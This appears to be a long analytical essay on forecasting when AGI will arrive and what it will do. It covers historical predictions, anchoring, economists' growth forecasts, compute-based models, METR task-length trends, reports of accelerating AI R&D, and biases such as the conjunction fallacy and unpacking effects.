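Sceptics often use a different historical record, that of earlier forecasts. According to an old joke, AGI has been twenty years away ever since research began. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested this on 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, the earliest from 1950. More than a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away. Experts' dates looked much like those of non-experts.

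These data support a weaker claim than the joke. Most of the predictions fell outside the 15-to-25-year band. They were public statements rather than answers from a representative sample, and people with a striking date in mind are more likely to announce it. Armstrong and Sotala often had to turn a loose remark into a single year. The predictors also defined human-level AI differently, so some of the agreement may be accidental.

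Even if forecasters always predicted that AGI was the same number of years away, that wouldn't prove they had reasoned badly. Suppose a forecaster believes that AGI has a 3% chance of arriving in any year, whatever has happened before. The chance that it still hasn't arrived after t years is 0.97 to the power t, which falls to one half after about 23 years. If she forecasts in 1990, her median year is 2013. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2013, her median year becomes 2036. The two forecasts are consistent, because in 1990 she gave AGI only an even chance of arriving by 2013.

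However, she can't stay certain of that 3% forever. If it had been correct since 1956, the chance of seventy years without success would have been only 12%, so the failures so far favour a lower estimate. A forecaster who is unsure of the yearly chance should lower it as failures accumulate, as Davidson's formula does. If her median is 23 years away under that formula, ten more years of failure should push it to 33 years away. To keep it at 23, she needs evidence of progress that offsets those failures.

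Forecast horizons have varied across recent surveys. The AI Impacts forecast for high-level machine intelligence went from about 38 years away in 2022 to 24 years away in 2023. The LEAP experts' conditional median of 2050, given in 2026, was also 24 years away, though for a different milestone. Sceptics ridicule forecasts with this horizon, but at least in the AI Impacts surveys, the horizon had been longer the year before.

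### Numbers on the page

Records can also influence forecasters in a less reasonable way, through anchoring, in which people's estimates shift toward a number they have just seen. Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) describes the classic demonstration. Participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number between 0 and 100, said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. Paying participants for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

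The wheel in the experiment provided no information about Africa, so the whole 20-point difference was an error. The number on a forecasting survey is usually relevant, which makes anchoring much harder to detect.

In LEAP's question about AI-assisted work hours, experts saw a baseline of 2% and gave a median forecast of 18%. The baseline was later revised to 4.1%, but we don't know whether the original figure lowered the forecasts, because every expert saw it. Without it, they might have guessed a current share of 1% and forecast less, or guessed 10% and forecast more.

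A control group would help, but a difference between groups would not by itself show anchoring. Suppose LEAP had shown 2% to a random half of the panel and 4.1% to the other half. A panelist who expects the share to grow ninefold should answer 18% after seeing 2%, and 37% after seeing 4.1%. One who expects it to rise by 16 percentage points should answer 18% and about 20%. Each would be using the baseline sensibly, and would answer differently in the two groups because the facts provided were different. To isolate anchoring, researchers would need to show a number that panelists knew to be irrelevant, or give everyone the same facts and vary which number was most prominent.

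In the written explanations that LEAP collects, panelists with low forecasts tend to cite base rates, while those with high forecasts mostly ignore them or argue that AI breaks the historical pattern. This fits the idea that thinking about base rates makes people more cautious, but panelists' forecasts could also influence whether they cite base rates. When asked for a reason, people who already expect little change can find many more precedents to cite than people who expect a lot. Telling these explanations apart would require an experiment that prompts some panelists to consider base rates before they answer.

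### What economists expect AI to do to growth

The clearest case of forecasts staying close to the historical record involves AI's effects rather than its arrival. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the US public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took participants about eight hours on average. Only about 3% of the invited experts finished it. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, so Karger and colleagues reweighted their answers by experience and region.

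Participants gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI capabilities by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take a person five days, automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells, and robotic taxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid scenario, AI is better than people at most mental and physical work. The slow and rapid scenarios were much like those in LEAP's disputed question.

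An ability counted only if AI could perform the task as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The instructions warned that regulation and other obstacles could delay the use of these systems.

On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 38.6% chance, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. They therefore put the chance of at least moderate progress within about five years at 61.4%, compared with 55% for the superforecasters and 62% for the AI experts.

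The median economist expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year in 2025–2029, barely above the 2.4% of the previous five years, and by the same 2.5% in 2045–2049. Even when they assumed the rapid scenario, economists forecast growth of only 3.3% a year at the end of this decade and 3.5% by mid-century. The AI experts' median for mid-century was higher, at 5.3%, but still far below the 30% growth that some writers on AI have discussed.

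Karger and colleagues calculate that small differences in growth would add up to an economy 25% larger in 2050 under the rapid scenario than under the economists' overall forecast. If progress is rapid, the economists also expected much larger changes in work and wealth, with the share of adults working or looking for work falling from about 62% to 55% by 2050 and the richest tenth of households owning 80% of all wealth. The United States has seen similar figures before, though in very different circumstances. Participation was last that low before women entered the workforce in large numbers, and wealth was last that concentrated in the late 1930s.

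### Do the answers fit together?

A 61.4% chance of major progress and an ordinary growth forecast may look contradictory. We can check by multiplying the expected growth in each scenario by the probability of that scenario and adding the results. For the economists' forecasts for 2025–2029:

0.386 × 2.0% + 0.474 × 2.6% + 0.140 × 3.3% = 2.5%

This matches their overall forecast. The same calculation for 2045–2049 works for economists and superforecasters, but less well for AI experts:

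| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Weighted average | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| AI experts | 2.6% | 4.0% | 5.3% | 3.7% | 3.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.2% | 2.6% | 4.0% | 2.6% | 2.5% |

The arithmetic is only a rough test, because the weighting rule holds exactly for one person's average expectations, while these growth figures are medians taken separately across a group. The AI experts disagreed widely about mid-century growth, so the mismatch in their row may come from how the medians combine rather than from inconsistent reasoning. The good match among economists is also only modest evidence of consistent reasoning, because Karger and colleagues flagged inconsistent answers and let people revise them, though they report that the revisions made little difference to the overall results.

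Still, the check shows that the economists' growth forecast was low because they expected faster AI progress to add little to growth, not because they overlooked AI. They thought moderate progress would add only about half a percentage point compared with slow progress. An economist who was certain of the rapid scenario and otherwise agreed with the median would still forecast only 3.5% growth for mid-century.

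### Where the disagreement lies

The economist Tom Cunningham had argued that forecasters disagree mostly about how fast AI will improve, and much less about its effect on the economy. Karger and colleagues tested this by breaking down the variation in the growth forecasts.

They fitted a probability distribution to each economist's answers and pooled the results. Imagine picking a scenario at random, according to the group's probabilities, then picking an economist, then drawing a growth rate from what she expects in that scenario. The result would vary from one draw to the next for four reasons. For growth in 2025–2029, they contributed as follows:

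| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist is unsure about growth, even within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Economists expect different growth in the same scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist is unsure which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Economists give the scenarios different probabilities | 0.3% |

Most of the variation comes from each person's own uncertainty. The disagreement between forecasters is almost entirely about growth within a scenario rather than how likely each scenario is. Karger and colleagues conclude that Cunningham was wrong, at least about these forecasters.

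The method doesn't guarantee this result. In the paper's illustration, two imaginary forecasters expect growth of 8% and 6% if progress is rapid, and about 2% otherwise. One gives rapid progress a 40% chance and the other 10%. Disagreement about the scenarios' probabilities then contributes 11% of the variation, and disagreement about growth within a scenario only 3%.

The comparison also explains why the real figure is only 0.3%. The economists disagree about AI's progress, but that disagreement barely affects their growth forecasts. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a probability of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. The median economist expected growth to be only about one percentage point higher in that scenario than otherwise, so moving from 6.7% to 20% changes the overall forecast by about 0.13 points.

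The analysis also merges the slow and moderate scenarios, because participants gave full ranges only for the rapid scenario and for growth overall. Two economists who disagree about whether AI progress will be slow or moderate therefore appear to disagree about growth within a single scenario. The economists disagreed widely about AI progress, with the middle half giving the slow scenario a probability between 17% and 60%. Karger and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that people may have imagined different AI abilities under the same label, though they think it had little effect. Their conclusion probably still holds, since economists' growth forecasts for the rapid scenario alone differ considerably, but the contrast with Cunningham is weaker than the percentages make it look.

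### Respect for history or too much of it

The economists' most common reason for expecting modest growth was that new technologies spread slowly and unevenly. They pointed to electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity measurably. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. Superforecasters were the only group whose leading reason was the historical growth trend.

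On this view, 2.5% growth is fairly optimistic. Eight of the nine institutional forecasts that Karger and colleagues collected for 2025–2029 were between 1.9% and 2.1%, and the two for mid-century were 1.3% and 1.6%. If growth would otherwise slow as the population ages, even 2.5% requires a substantial contribution from AI or something else. Growth averaged about 4% a year during the boom from 1951 to 1973, when the population was growing faster, so 3.5% in an ageing country would be impressive.

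Karger and colleagues also suggest that participants may have stuck too closely to the historical data, which the survey displayed prominently next to the questions. The forecasts for the rapid scenario give some reason to suspect this. Slow adoption is a good reason to expect little extra growth by 2030, when the new systems would have only just appeared, but a weaker one for 2045–2049, after people have had at least fourteen years to use them. Yet the median economist added only 0.2 percentage points between the two periods. Precedents such as electrification might justify such a small increase, but they involved technologies that couldn't do research or run a factory themselves.

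The economists' ranges were less tied to the past than their medians. For mid-century growth under rapid AI progress, the median economist gave a 10% chance that growth would be 7% a year or more and a 10% chance that it would be 1% or less. Some worried that rapid progress could reduce growth by causing unrest or catastrophe. Forecasters who only extended the past trend would have had little reason to give such a wide range.

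Comparing surveys doesn't settle the matter either. Karger and colleagues also asked about AI-assisted work hours, using a baseline of 3.35%, and the median economist forecast 10.1% for 2030. LEAP's experts had a lower baseline, 2%, but gave a higher forecast, 18%. If the baselines were the main influence, we would expect the opposite. But LEAP's panel also included computer scientists and people from AI companies, who may expect faster adoption.

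The economists' growth forecasts, which stayed near the long, steady record of US growth, are indirect evidence about AI timelines. AI capabilities have no comparable record, and the same economists gave better-than-even odds that within about five years AI systems would be able to do nearly any five-day programming job. Historical data may therefore restrain forecasts of AI's consequences more than forecasts of when it will arrive. A future survey could test how much of that restraint comes from seeing the growth chart by showing it to a random half of the economists and only describing the same figures in words to the rest.

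## Trends in compute, benchmarks and task length

AI has no record as long or as steady as that of US economic growth, but computing power and test performance have risen for years and people have measured both. To turn a trend like this into a date, a forecaster needs today's level, the level at which the milestone would arrive, and a growth rate. If the quantity grows by the same factor every year, then:

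years to the milestone = log(level required ÷ today's level) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

Suppose AGI would take a million times as much computing as the largest AI project has used so far. If the computing used by the largest project grows fourfold each year, it will reach that level in about ten years. If it grows by 50% each year, it will take about 34 years. Researchers can measure today's level and the past growth rate, but they have to guess the level AGI requires because nobody has built it yet.

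### Dates from computing power

In her 2020 biological anchors model, Ajeya Cotra used comparisons with biology to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system, meaning one with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution. The lowest estimate was based on the computation a human brain performs while a person grows up. The highest, many orders of magnitude larger, was based on all the computation that animals' nervous systems performed during evolution. She spread her probability over these and several estimates in between. She then projected how quickly better algorithms would reduce the requirement, how quickly computing would get cheaper, and how much the biggest developers would spend. In the model, transformative AI arrives when a developer can afford the required computation. Because every input was uncertain, the output was a distribution of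 dates, with a median of about 2050.

Epoch AI released its Direct Approach model in May 2023. It follows similar steps but gets the requirement from scaling laws, formulas fitted to past training runs that relate a language model's errors to the computing used to train it. Epoch extended these formulas to the point where a reader would struggle to tell a language model's text from a person's, even over a passage as long as a scientific paper. Rose Hadshar reported, in a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, that the Direct Approach model with Epoch's default inputs gave transformative AI a 70% chance by 2050 and a median year of 2036. The defaults extended past trends, and Epoch warned readers not to take the result as its authors' overall opinion.

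Hadshar then replaced some of Epoch's inputs with forecasts that XPT participants had made in 2022:

| Source of inputs | Yearly growth in spending on the largest training run | Yearly gain from better algorithms | Time for a thousandfold increase | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch | 34% to 91% | 1.6 to 4.5 times | 5 years | 2036 |
| XPT experts | 6% to 20% | 1.4 to 1.7 times | 12 years | 2052 |
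| XPT superforecasters | 6% to 11% | 1.2 to 1.6 times | 17 years | 2065 |

The thousandfold column is a rough calculation from the middle of each pair of ranges. It leaves out cheaper hardware, which would shorten all three times. The ranges aren't quite comparable, because Epoch's cover 80% of the probability and the XPT ones cover 90%. Hadshar's post also gives a second, higher range for Epoch's algorithmic gain. Still, the superforecasters' inputs moved the median by 29 years without changing the model's estimate of the computing required. Growth in spending made the most difference, followed by progress in algorithms.

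The XPT and Epoch ranges for spending growth don't overlap, partly because Hadshar averaged the XPT growth rates over the 26 years from 2024 to 2050. If the cost of a $60 million training run grew by 91% a year for that long, it would exceed a quadrillion dollars, over ten times the world's current annual output. The trend has to end well before then, so even someone who expects rapid growth for a while should give a lower average. But growth of 11% a year is only a fifteenfold increase by 2050, and spending would increase that much in about six years at the middle of Epoch's range.

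In their written explanations, participants interpreted the same records differently. Some saw that the largest training runs had cost around $10 million for several years and concluded that spending was levelling off. Others followed Cotra and expected fast growth until company budgets limited it. On algorithmic progress, participants had data showing that training on an image-recognition task had become 44 times more efficient in seven years. At that pace, efficiency would increase another 222-fold over the ten years to 2030, but some participants objected that such rates are hard to sustain and usually fall back towards the average.

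XPT participants also gave their own probabilities of transformative AI by 2070, which the tournament defined as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%. The superforecasters' median was 3.75%, while the Direct Approach gave 53% with their inputs. The experts' median was 16%, and the model gave 65% with their inputs. Hadshar cautions that the model's output doesn't represent participants' overall views. Many of them may have rejected its central assumption, that enough computing produces transformative AI. They may also have doubted that even very capable AI would raise growth that much, as the economists in the survey by Karger and colleagues did. In either case, we can infer little about participants' timelines from their views on spending and algorithms unless we also know what they expected those trends to lead to.

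Compute-based models have since forecast earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues reported in early 2026 that these models' central estimates were in the 2030s.

### How METR measures task length

Computing is an input to AI, and a forecast based on it has to assume what the input will buy. METR's time horizon measures performance directly. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation uses more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can mark automatically. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has no reliable times and uses estimates instead. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to show how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. We can write the curve as:

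chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon and b describes how steeply success falls with length. When METR first measured Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes and the 80% horizon was 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those figures make b about 0.58. On the same curve, the model has a 43% chance of completing an eight-hour task, and its success rate reaches 99% only for tasks that take a person about seven seconds or less. Because the horizon varies so much with the success rate, it means little unless that rate is given. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them.

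A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long the AI works alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times come from people who are new to the project. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, and someone who already knew the code might need much less time.

### Which years to extend

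METR fits an exponential trend to the horizons, with a constant doubling time. It also tried a straight line and a hyperbola (a curve that accelerates until it reaches infinity at a particular date) on models released up to March 2025, and both fitted worse. METR rejects an S-shaped curve because it has seen no sign of growth slowing. The early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

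The doubling time still depends on the years in the fit. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), the forecaster Ryan Greenblatt put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. He had earlier found it plausible that AI would reach an eight-hour horizon at 50% success by around August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of just over two hours. Progress in 2025 was therefore faster than the historical trend but slower than the jump Greenblatt had considered possible, so two forecasters could reasonably have moved their dates in opposite directions after the GPT-5 result.

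The measured doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR expanded its task set in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89 (METR, 2026). The new tasks lowered the time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones and so have a slightly different trend.

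Differences in doubling time matter most for distant milestones. In April 2026 the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. Reaching a working month of 167 hours would take 6.8 more doublings. The horizon would get there in December 2027 if each doubling took 89 days, and in March 2030 if each took 210 days.

### Running out of hard tasks

To measure a model, METR needs some tasks the model can do and some it can't. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, and its estimated 50% horizon of 12 hours had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.7 doublings apart, which is more than two years of progress at a doubling time of seven months. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, concluded that the apparent acceleration of the preceding months could be a statistical artefact.

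The same month, METR (2026) described even the expanded task set as nearly saturated in a progress report. As a task set saturates, small choices in the analysis have larger effects. In March, METR (2026) explained that fixing a curve-fitting error had cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, while earlier models' horizons changed less. In May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

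The doubling time seems more robust than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times, which METR had treated as exact. Every version of the reanalysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change them by a factor of 2.3. A change of that size would shift a predicted date by about five months if horizons doubled every 4.2 months. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to its stronger professionals, a possible bias that ErnestScribbler raises and that the public data can't rule out.

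On November 20, 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the update includes much longer tasks and finds that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, with that length doubling roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are best treated as provisional because Faisal takes them from a report in The Information. He adds that models still fell short of people on work that requires judgement.

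Extending a trend can also produce dates that are much too late. One team measured how long a task AI systems can do without first writing out their reasoning. Using data from 2019 to April 2026, the team's median forecast was that this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Later in 2026, the team's *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* put that model's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is loose because Astra was close to saturating the set of tasks, but even the lower bound of 8 minutes exceeds the forecast for 2028.

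### What LEAP's panelists expected

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panelists how long the longest 80% time horizon would be at the end of 2026, and when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more.

Going from 1.5 hours to 8 takes 2.4 doublings. Counting from April 20, when the survey opened, a doubling time of 4.2 months gives a date in early 2027. At 207 days, close to the long-run pace, the date is September 2027. So the disagreement over which years to extend changes the answer by only about half a year. The panelists' medians were later than both dates, and for experts and the public much later:

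| Group | Median horizon for end of 2026 | Implied doubling time in 2026 | Median year for 8 hours | Implied doubling time after 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 7 months | 2030 | 34 to 39 months |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 7 months | 2028 | 15 to 20 months |
| Public | 3 hours | 8 months | 2037 | 89 to 93 months |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the horizon reaches eight hours in the middle or at the end of the year named. The experts' forecast of 2030 implies that the horizon doubles about every 21 to 23 months from April 2026, three times slower than the long-run trend. But their forecast for 2026 stayed on that trend, so all of the slowdown would have to come after 2026, with each doubling taking about three years.

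As with LEAP's AGI forecasts, the medians may not describe any individual expert. In a hypothetical panel of three, one expert expects a horizon of 6 hours by the end of 2026 and, after a long stall, 8 hours in 2030. Another expects 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 and 8 hours in late 2027, and the last expects 1.8 hours by the end of 2026 and 8 hours in 2032. The medians are 3.4 hours and 2030, but nobody on the panel gave both answers.

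The medians still imply that at least some experts expected growth to slow or answered the two questions inconsistently. If everyone had expected a constant doubling time from the same starting point, whoever expected the longest horizon in 2026 would also have given the earliest date for 8 hours. The same person would then be in the middle on both questions, and both medians would fit a single curve with a constant doubling time, which they don't. In the imaginary panel, only the first person expects a slowdown.

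The Mythos result of 3 hours 6 minutes, which METR added three days before the survey closed, left only 1.4 doublings to go. Those would take until about the end of October 2026 if each took 4.2 months, or until February 2027 if each took 207 days. Panelists who answered before May 8 couldn't have used this result.

### Reasons to expect a slowdown

Compute is the most obvious limit. When METR wrote about a possible acceleration in 2025, it noted that even the current rate of progress required a potentially unsustainable pace of investment. If time horizons grow because companies keep multiplying their spending, growth should slow once companies can't keep doing so. This could well slow growth around 2030, but it is a weaker reason to expect a sharp slowdown in 2027, only a few months after the period in which the experts expected growth to continue on trend.

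Measurement limits could also delay the date. For Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon was nearly eleven times the 80% horizon. With a curve of that shape, a model with an 80% horizon of 8 hours would have a 50% horizon of about 86 hours, far beyond what METR could measure reliably in May 2026. Panelists who were forecasting METR's published figures therefore had reason to allow time for METR to build new tasks. The wording "8 hours or more" may also have added some years, because a model that just reaches 80% on eight-hour tasks will do worse on longer ones. A panelist who took the wording literally would have been forecasting a harder milestone.

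Some panelists may also have had ordinary work in mind. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's tasks are too artificial to be much evidence about real jobs, because they rarely involve other people, limited resources or mistakes with serious consequences. METR acknowledges these differences and has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. Witkin also objects that the human completion times come from a small, biased sample.

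Evidence from inside AI companies supports the complaint. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that AI systems have an 80% horizon of about 9 minutes on real work at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his own correction for faulty tools and ambiguous or impossible tasks. He calculates that METR's trend, applied to the models' scores on a general index of AI capability, would predict 80% horizons 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI, which is almost nine hours in OpenAI's case. By that extrapolation, AI had roughly reached LEAP's eight-hour milestone in late 2026, about four years before the experts' median, but its estimated horizon on the companies' own work was far shorter.

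If METR's figures were always 33 times too long, the trend could still be used to forecast real work. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so real work would lag the benchmark by 21 months at 4.2 months per doubling. Naam argues that the gap is widening, which would make the delay longer. But performance in the companies' data is improving quickly by another measure. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the estimated success rate of agents working alone on research tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% in March 2026 to 35% in October. The odds of success grew about 3.6 times in those seven months, and if they kept growing at that rate, the success rate would reach 80% around September 2027. This extrapolation uses only two points, and the average hides large differences between tasks, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some kinds of code. Still, it is based on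 real work, though at only one company, and it also gives a date well before 2030.

None of these reasons seems strong enough to justify a three-year doubling time starting in 2027. A forecaster defending 2030 for METR's benchmark would need to expect an early limit on compute, a long delay in measurement, or both.

### A break in the trend

Progress could also speed up if AI systems take over AI research. In August 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute published a pilot study of how likely forecasters thought this was and which test results would change their minds. It involved only 8 experts, all with some experience of forecasting AI, and 10 superforecasters.

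They estimated the chance that effective compute would start growing three times as fast before 2029. Effective compute combines the amount of computing with improvements in algorithms, so a developer who uses twice the computing, with algorithms that need half as much for the same result, has increased it fourfold. The acceleration would count if effective compute grew as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. This requires cubing the yearly growth factor. If effective compute had grown tenfold a year, for example, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year for two years.

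The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Both groups thought it unlikely that computing itself would accelerate that much. They expected the fastest gains to come from improving models after their initial training.

Participants then repeated the forecast under several hypothetical test results. In one, AI systems did better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long research projects. The experts' median barely moved, to 20.5%, but the superforecasters' rose to 18%. If each median is treated as one person's forecast, the odds form of Bayes' rule implies a likelihood ratio of about 2.5 for the superforecasters and about 1 for the experts. The experts may already have expected AI to manage such projects. Neither group thought success on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks, would be very informative, since many of them already expected AI to beat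 people on it by 2027.

The experts in the pilot thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, while some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. The groups disagreed even more about what would follow. For each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, the superforecasters' median probability was below 0.5% and the experts' was above 18%. Assuming a threefold or tenfold acceleration didn't close that gap. METR calls the results only suggestive, because the sample was small and some answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

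Fifteen months later, METR reported evidence of an acceleration at Anthropic. Its researchers spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and concluded that, by October 2026, Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though it was very uncertain about that figure, and was confident that faster growth in computing wasn't the cause. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that increased spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration.

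A twofold acceleration at one company doesn't settle the pilot's question, which required a threefold acceleration lasting two years. METR also compared Anthropic's progress with a different period, when growth may have been unusually slow. But METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing or data to further progress over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion because it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the work. If it is right, the slowdown that LEAP's medians imply for 2027 becomes harder to defend.

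People reacted to the report according to what they had expected. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi wrote that he made only minor changes to his views because he had already made the major ones. He noted that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Kokotajlo wrote that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, now seemed likely to happen in 2027 after all. Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying it could help competitors. Outsiders couldn't check the data themselves, so those who revised their forecasts because of the report were relying largely on METR's judgement.

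## How a story changes a probability

A benchmark trend gives forecasters a line to extend, whereas a scenario gives them a chain of events leading from today to the milestone. Probability theory limits how likely such a chain can be. Suppose a scenario reaches AGI by 2035 in ten steps, each with an 80% chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole chain is:

0.8 × 0.8 × … × 0.8 (ten times) = 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%

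An eleventh step with the same chance would lower the story's probability to about 9%. Nothing the writer adds can raise it, because every future that matches the longer story also matches the shorter one. Yet people often find the longer story easier to believe.

### Russia invades Poland

*Extensional versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) tested whether professional forecasters make this mistake. The participants were 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most worked as analysts for companies, universities or research institutes, and many had used scenarios in their jobs. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations at some time in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. Both groups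 answered on the same nine-point scale, from less than 0.01% to 50% or more.

The average answer was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the suspension together. (These are geometric means, which limit the effect of a few high answers.) The forecasters rated the more detailed event more than three times as likely, although it can't happen without the suspension.

The researchers found the same pattern with other events. Forecasters put the chance of a 30% drop in US oil consumption at 0.22%, but put the chance of the same drop together with a dramatic rise in oil prices at 0.36%. In a separate study, 245 Canadian students rated a California earthquake causing a flood that drowned more than 1,000 people as likelier (3.1%) than a flood that deadly anywhere in North America, from any cause (2.2%).

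No forecaster saw both versions of a question. *Conjunction Fallacy*, a forum post that applies the result to futurists and their detailed predictions, points out that a reasonable misreading therefore can't explain the result. Someone who saw both versions might have taken "suspension" to mean "suspension without an invasion", but the group asked only about a suspension had no reason to.

The two averages are inconsistent, so at least one was wrong, but the design also doesn't show which. The first group may not have thought of Poland. If the second group's 0.47% was right, the chance of a suspension for any reason was at least that high, and the story had corrected an estimate that was too low. Neither event happened in 1983, but that is almost no evidence about probabilities this small. We therefore can't conclude that the story made the forecasts less accurate.

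Tversky and Kahneman suggested that it is easier to judge how likely an effect is if its cause happens than how likely both are to happen. The first probability is higher, and it acts as an anchor that pulls up estimates of the second. Some evidence for this came from questions about a health survey. Students estimated what percentage of the men surveyed had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second group is part of the first, but 65% of the students gave it the higher figure. Their average estimate for that group was 45%. When other students estimated what percentage of the men over 55 had had a heart attack, the average was 59%. So the students who made the error hadn't simply answered that question instead, though thinking about it may have pulled their estimates up.

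Surveys can reduce this confusion by asking about the cause and its effect separately, as Karger and colleagues did with rapid AI progress and economic growth. In the health survey, the error rate fell from 65% to 31% when students first estimated how many of the men were over 55, to 25% when the question was about 100 men instead of percentages, and to 11% with both changes. A forecaster could similarly ask in how many of 100 possible futures AI has automated AI research by 2030, and in how many of those AGI then arrives by 2035. This may not work as well, because possible futures are harder to count than men in a survey.

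The size of the effect seems to depend on whether people would have thought of the cause themselves. Tversky and Kahneman speculated that the oil story added less because anyone who imagines a large drop in consumption already thinks of high prices. They saw something similar when students ranked possible findings about a man under police investigation. The students thought it more likely that he had killed an employee when the statement included a motive, to stop the employee from talking to the police. In such problems, a motive usually raised the estimate if it explained the act, was fairly likely in itself and didn't come to mind at once. If the same holds for AI, a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research should affect a newcomer more than a researcher who has discussed that possibility for years.

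### Splitting the future into pieces

People's estimates can also rise when a question splits one outcome into several and asks about each. Psychologists call this an unpacking effect. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2035 and an 80% chance of coming later or never. Someone then asks her about three non-overlapping routes to AGI by 2035. She gives 15% to larger versions of today's systems, 12% to AI systems that automate AI research and 8% to a new kind of algorithm. Her estimates for arrival by 2035 now add up to 35%, which brings her total to 115% when combined with the 80% she gave to later or never.

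The psychologist Philip Tetlock reports in his book *Expert Political Judgment* that political experts who broke possible futures down into more specific ones gave them probabilities that added up to more than one. A review by the investment research site CXO Advisory calls this the danger of open-mindedness. The book's best forecasters were open-minded people who appreciated complexity and argued with themselves, so a habit that generally helped them could also make their probabilities incoherent.

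Intelligence analysts have the same difficulty. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* compared analysts who used the analysis of competing hypotheses, a technique for checking evidence against several explanations, with analysts who didn't. Both groups showed unpacking effects, and the technique didn't improve accuracy. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities afterwards so that they added up properly, and then averaging across analysts, cut the average error by 61%.

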